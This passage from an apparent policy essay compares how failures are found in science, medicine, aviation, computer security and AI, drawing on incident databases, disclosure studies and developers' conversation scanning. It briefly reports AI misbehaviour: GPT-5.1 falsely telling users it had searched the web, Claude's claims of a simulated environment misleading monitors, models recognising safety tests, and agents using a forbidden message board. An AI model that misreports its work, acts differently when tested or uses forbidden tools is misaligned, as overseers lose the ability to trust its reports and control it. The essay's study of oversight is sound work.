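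Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples of the work. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event.

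In 950 of these cases (50%), the company didn't mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 (44%), it mentioned the risk both times. Companies added the risk after the incident in only 99 cases (5%) and dropped it in seven.

Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of that type of risk in its filings and continued to do so. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after.

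Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as false answers, unreliable behaviour and security holes, but behind only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to independent news. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to whether anyone can make the company pay. A car owner can sue over a driver-assistance system that crashes, but no single reader can sue over less reliable news. This explanation is reasonable, but it is an inference, because they observed what companies disclosed and not what the incidents cost those companies.

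Even when a company had warned of a risk, it rarely acknowledged in its filings that the harm had happened. Companies reported the incident in a filing in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). In 45% of the cases where the company had already disclosed the risk, the passage about it stayed exactly the same after the incident. Companies may have discussed the other incidents in a blog post or with a regulator, and most were already in the news, so this doesn't show that they hid them. But someone reading the filings would learn very little about what had gone wrong.

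A general warning about a type of risk counted as a match even if it described nothing like the actual event, so the real gap is probably wider than half. Disclosure is improving, though. Companies made no matching disclosure before or after 68% of the incidents from 2022, but that share fell to 26% for incidents from the first half of 2026. The study leaves out companies without SEC filings, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

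### Borrowing from medicine and aviation

Other industries have spent decades working out how to collect reports of harm. When a patient in the United States reacts badly to a drug, the doctor, the manufacturer or the patient can report it through MedWatch, which has different forms for different groups. Regulators look through these adverse-event reports for patterns that can't be seen in any single one.

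The same approach could help with failures that each user sees only once. In the earlier example, a chatbot with a million daily conversations gave 100 people a day the same dangerous answer. If one in a hundred of them reported it, a shared system would receive about 30 similar reports in a month, which should be enough for its staff to recognise a fault.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine. They found that few reporting systems succeed both in helping people learn from mistakes and in punishing them. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting an error has a reason not to report it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a confidential one in which companies' staff share mistakes and a public one through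 which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate ones for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. A study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife estimated that the regulator's systems captured 91% of them. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports, but they added details to another 7% that others had submitted. Similarly, when an AI system gives a wrong drug dose, the developer has the logs, but a pharmacist knows the correct dose.

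Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose two tiers of reporting. Companies would have to report a short list of severe events, while anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms and near misses. They argue that a broad compulsory rule would backfire, because companies unsure what counts would either hold back or send in a flood of poor reports. The Californian and New York laws resemble the mandatory tier, with a very short list, and neither creates the voluntary one. California lets the public report, but only incidents that meet the same narrow definition.

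The lower tier would need a large staff, or software that could group similar reports reliably. If a billion people use chatbots and one in a thousand reports one bad answer a year, reviewing the million reports at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that then tested AI models, had a budget of only $10 million for 2024. A public authority has less reason than a developer to reject complaints, but without enough staff it could leave them unanswered for as long as journals do.

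Adverse-event systems also depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. Reports of the dangerous chatbot answer would accumulate because some users would recognise the danger. The system would receive no reports about the hiring filter, because every rejected applicant got an ordinary rejection.

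## How far the comparison with science holds

The case for applying the lessons of science to AI rests on four claims:

1. Insiders and unofficial outsiders found most of the serious misconduct in science, while the people whose job was to check found little of it.
2. This happened because official checkers have conflicts of interest, because checking is costly, and because few people can see the evidence.
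3. AI developers, and the organisations that use their systems, are in the same position.
4. The same kinds of finder will therefore matter for AI, so somebody should pay them, protect them and act on their reports.

All four have some support, but developers differ from journals in ways that weaken the comparison for many kinds of failure.

### Fraud, honest error and undiscovered cases

The record on fraud fits the claim about insiders and outsiders. *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* found that whistleblowers with inside information exposed most frauds, and Bishop found that critics had publicly questioned 58% of highly cited retracted papers before journals withdrew them. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of statistical methods for spotting suspicious results in psychology, reports that every fabrication case it covers came to light only because individuals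 noticed something odd and pursued it on their own initiative. Colleagues rarely suspect a scientist they admire, which protected several of the offenders.

By contrast, authors started at least 40% of the retractions for honest error that Baldridge and colleagues studied. In AI, the developer is the counterpart of the author. Most AI failures are accidents, so they are more like honest errors than fraud. On that view, science gives a reason to expect developers to find many of their own failures without help from volunteers.

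However, authors may have found so many of these errors only because few other people could see the data.

Retracted papers are also a tiny sample of unreliable ones. According to *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), about 0.02–0.04% of all articles are retracted, while estimates of how much of the rest is unreliable run from 40% to over 80%. Even with the highest retraction rate and the lowest estimate of unreliable work, there would be about 1,000 unreliable papers for every retracted one. "Unreliable" presumably covers far more than fraud, but *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* cites growing evidence that known frauds are only the "tip of the iceberg".

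Insiders and outsiders found most of the known misconduct in science, but that may be a small part of the total. When Aquarius and colleagues audited 608 animal studies, only 12 of the 243 problematic papers had already come to light in some other way. The missed cases make the volunteers' record less impressive, but official checkers missed them too. If the AI field copied science's arrangements exactly, it could end up missing most failures.

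### Easy images or poor incentives

Sleuths' success might have little to do with conflicts of interest. A trained reader can spot a duplicated western blot in a published paper, whereas Diederik Stapel's invented questionnaire data fooled readers for years. If sleuths do well mainly because biology papers contain images that are easy to check, their record is a poor guide to AI systems that produce no such evidence.

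Access to evidence matters a great deal. John Carlisle caught far more false data once his journal began routinely asking for patients' records, though his job and employer stayed the same.

But ease of checking can't explain what journals do once they have seen the evidence. Yoshitaka Fujii's papers stood for twelve years after a published letter questioned his data, and Shivantha and colleagues were still waiting for decisions on 70% of the suspect papers they had reported. Access helps to explain who notices a problem, while conflicts of interest and cost help to explain why so little happens next. Bishop estimates that one employee could read all the new PubPeer comments relevant to a publisher in about 40 minutes a day. Following up a complaint costs much more than reading it, but cost is a weak excuse for not reading the comments at all.

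The clearest evidence that conflicts of interest matter comes from outside science. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported much more truthfully after factories stopped choosing and paying them, although other rules changed at the same time.

### A journal that rewrites itself

Unlike a published paper, which is fixed and public, an AI system changes and answers people in private. Suppose a journal worked this way, with the text of each paper changing every night and differing slightly from reader to reader. The publisher stores every version, but readers have only the copies they save. One paper recommends a drug dose, and 5% of its versions give ten times the right amount.

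If a paper showed the wrong dose 5% of the time it was opened, a reader who saw the error might report it on PubPeer. If ten other people then opened the paper to check, there would be about a 60% chance that all of them saw the correct dose, and they would reasonably conclude that the complaint was wrong. PubPeer's rule that comments must rest on publicly verifiable facts would then count against a true report.

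Most methods that strangers use would suffer in the same way. Software that compares an image with millions of others would have no stable library to search. Someone could still work out that a printed average is impossible, but only for their own copy, which the publisher could dismiss as a glitch or a forgery. Peer reviewers would have approved a text that no one would see again. Anyone trying to repeat the experiment would first have to decide which version of the methods to follow.

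A doctoral student who knows the experiment never took place would be unaffected, because that evidence was never in the text. The authors could still find a swapped column in their spreadsheet. A pharmacist could still recognise a dangerous dose, but would find it harder to prove where it came from. The publisher would gain the most, because only it could compare all the versions.

Readers could regain some of their power by saving and sharing copies. If 100 did, there would be a 96% chance that at least two had the wrong dose. Two people who independently received the same error would be much harder to dismiss than one.

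Publishers sometimes alter published papers without telling readers. Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) list 163 such articles in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*. Most cases are found when a sleuth notices that two versions don't match, and the team assumes it has found only a small minority. Elsevier, for example, silently replaced images in three papers and retracted the papers 4 to 12 months after someone noticed. The team wants publishers to log every change publicly. An AI developer could do something similar by announcing every update and attaching a version number to each answer, so that users could report exactly which version had failed.

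Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 closely resembled the case of the imaginary journal. Anthropic explained that its three changes had reached different groups of users on different dates. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Like the journal's readers, users had to compare what they had seen.

Old pooled conversations can still help outsiders find failures. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. OpenAI found that these conversations still give a good indication of which failures are rare and common in current use. Outsiders could continue them with a new model and look for faults, without seeing anyone's private messages. But they wouldn't learn much about uses that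 have become common since 2024, such as long programming sessions with an agent.

### What developers can find by machine

A journal editor usually has no raw data to search, but a chatbot's developer has millions of conversations and models that can read them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that a user's mood had worsened. The judges then looked for anything ChatGPT had done wrong. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the macro deleted whole rows instead. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults.

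More capable models detected faults more accurately on a test set labelled by human experts, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1.

OpenAI can also look for failures before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's answer and have the new model write another. They search the new answers for unfamiliar faults and count the familiar ones to predict how common they will be. OpenAI can then check the predictions against real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that models recognised standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but thought they were in a test in only 5.4% of real conversations. Using real conversations is therefore a substantial advantage, because a model that can tell it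 is being tested may behave better than usual.

Developers could become the main finders of failures that show up in ordinary conversations, because they have access to evidence that authors and journals lack. The claim that developers are in the same position as journals would then be wrong on this point.

The comparison with science could still be right about motives. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a forbidden message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and X's safety teams had reportedly warned managers about sexual images. Better scanning can only supply warnings, and both companies already had them.

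Scanning can also miss failures. Sheahan's method starts from a drop in the user's mood, so it is less likely to examine the conversation of someone who was grateful for bad medical advice. A hiring filter doesn't have conversations with the people it rejects, so there are none to scan. Many AI systems run inside hospitals, banks and other organisations, which may keep the records themselves and have nobody to search them.

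### Users who don't complain

People who use a faulty AI system often experience the failure directly, unlike readers of a fraudulent paper. A programmer, for example, finds out quickly when code won't run. If users generally noticed and reported failures, there would be less need for paid or specialist finders.

However, users usually give no overt sign of a failure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it identified a failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign in 79% of these, the signs were mixed in 9%, and the failure was clearly visible in 12%. In the most common pattern, the user simply left. In another, the chatbot gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

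A user who says nothing may still have recognised a bad answer and gone to look elsewhere. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign fell to 50%. The 79% is a better measure of what a company would miss by waiting for complaints than of what users overlook.

AI models assigned the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the basic classifications in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but they may have made the same mistakes.

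When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't react to them.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the result and tend to object when it is wrong. Users, like sleuths, therefore seem to be good at finding errors when they can judge the evidence in front of them. They are least useful to other users on subjects they know little about, which may be where they most need help.

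### Malfunctions and cover-ups

Most AI failures are easier to investigate than fraud, because a chatbot that gives a wrong dose has usually just malfunctioned, whereas Stapel had a reason to hide what he had done. This is another reason to compare AI failures with honest error.

But an AI system can produce a false account of its own work, which can mislead an investigator whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The Decoder describes a fault in GPT-5.1 that OpenAI's researchers called "Calculator Hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web. Claude's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated also misled the monitors that Anthropic later tested on its PyPI incident.

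People can also hide a malfunction after they learn of it, even though the machine itself has no motive to. A company that discovers a dangerous fault may face lawsuits and lose customers if it tells anyone, much as an author who discovers a mistake may face a retraction.

### What happened in computer security

Computer security is closer to AI in one respect, because the evidence of a break-in is mostly in private records of constantly changing systems. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the intrusions it investigates. Its *M-Trends* for 2011 reported that only 6% of victims had discovered the breach themselves. The figure was 31% for 2014, according to eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), and 52% for 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

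| Year of the intrusions | Victim detected it first | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6% | 416 days |
| 2014 | 31% | 205 days |
| 2024 | 43% | 11 days |
| 2025 | 52% | 14 days |

In 2025, outsiders alerted the victim in 34% of cases and the attackers did so in 14%. Ransomware attackers, who lock a company's files and demand payment, have to announce themselves, and they were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims detected about 60% of intrusions themselves.

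*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* attributes 5% of AI incidents to internal monitoring, which is close to Mandiant's 6% for 2011. But the AI figure comes from press reports, while Mandiant's figures come from cases in which someone called in its investigators, so they leave out companies that stop an intruder without help. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that AI is where computer security was in 2011 or that it will follow the same path.

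The mix of intrusions may also have changed. If ransomware makes up more of the cases than it did in 2011, the median time to detection would have fallen even if victims had become no better at noticing intruders. For espionage, where attackers try to stay hidden, the median was still 122 days in 2025. Even so, Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the recent rise in internal detection to organisations' better view of their own systems. The change since 2011 is also large enough to suggest that the share of intrusions detected internally needn't stay low.

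Companies have a stronger motive to find intruders than to find many AI failures, because a break-in harms the company that holds the records. When Grok produced sexual images of real women, the women suffered most of the harm. Claude Code's decline was more like a break-in in this respect, since Anthropic stood to lose customers. An AI developer may therefore improve faster at finding faults that annoy paying users than at finding those that hurt other people.

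Outsiders matter even in computer security. Victims had invested in monitoring for years and had a strong motive to look, but they still learned of about a third of the 2025 intrusions from someone else.

Companies can also lose the evidence. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, intruders remained for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep records for only 90 days, so they may be unable to tell how an intruder got in by the time they notice it. An AI developer that deletes old conversations to protect privacy would have the same difficulty tracing a failure that began a year earlier.

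### Which AI failures fit the argument

The argument works best for harm to people other than the paying user, provided that some of the evidence is public. Grok's sexual images were on X, so victims and researchers could show that it was producing them. The company had less to gain from looking for these images than its users had from requesting them. Outside pressure also seems to lead to action. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 57.5% of the incidents involved some recall, suspension or removal of a system, usually after harm and outside pressure. The figure is approximate because the cases were identified by keyword.

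The comparison also holds when staff know about a danger and managers don't act. Employees can know about a danger even if the product keeps changing or isn't public, so insiders would still be useful to the imaginary journal. Staff will need protection however good a company's automated monitoring becomes. *Addressing researcher fraud* cites evidence that whistleblowers in science often suffer disastrous consequences even when they are right, and that policies meant to protect them often do little in practice. It also warns that some accusations come from personal quarrels, so protection for the accuser has to come with a fair check of the evidence.

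Only part of the argument applies to a general decline in quality, or to a dangerous answer that appears once in thousands of conversations. Users may be the first to suffer from these failures, but one user's report is weak evidence. Paying for individual examples would probably achieve less than giving people a place to compare them and publishing a dated list of updates. Developers can also search for such faults automatically and often want to fix them. If they search well, they may find most of the faults before users do, and there will be less reason to pay outsiders to look.

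The argument fails for small differences in how a system treats groups of people, because sleuths, victims and staff are all unlikely to notice them. To find them in the hiring filter, an auditor needs the power to get data from the supplier and its customers. The closest parallel in science is an editor such as Carlisle, who could ask authors for their patients' data before accepting a paper.
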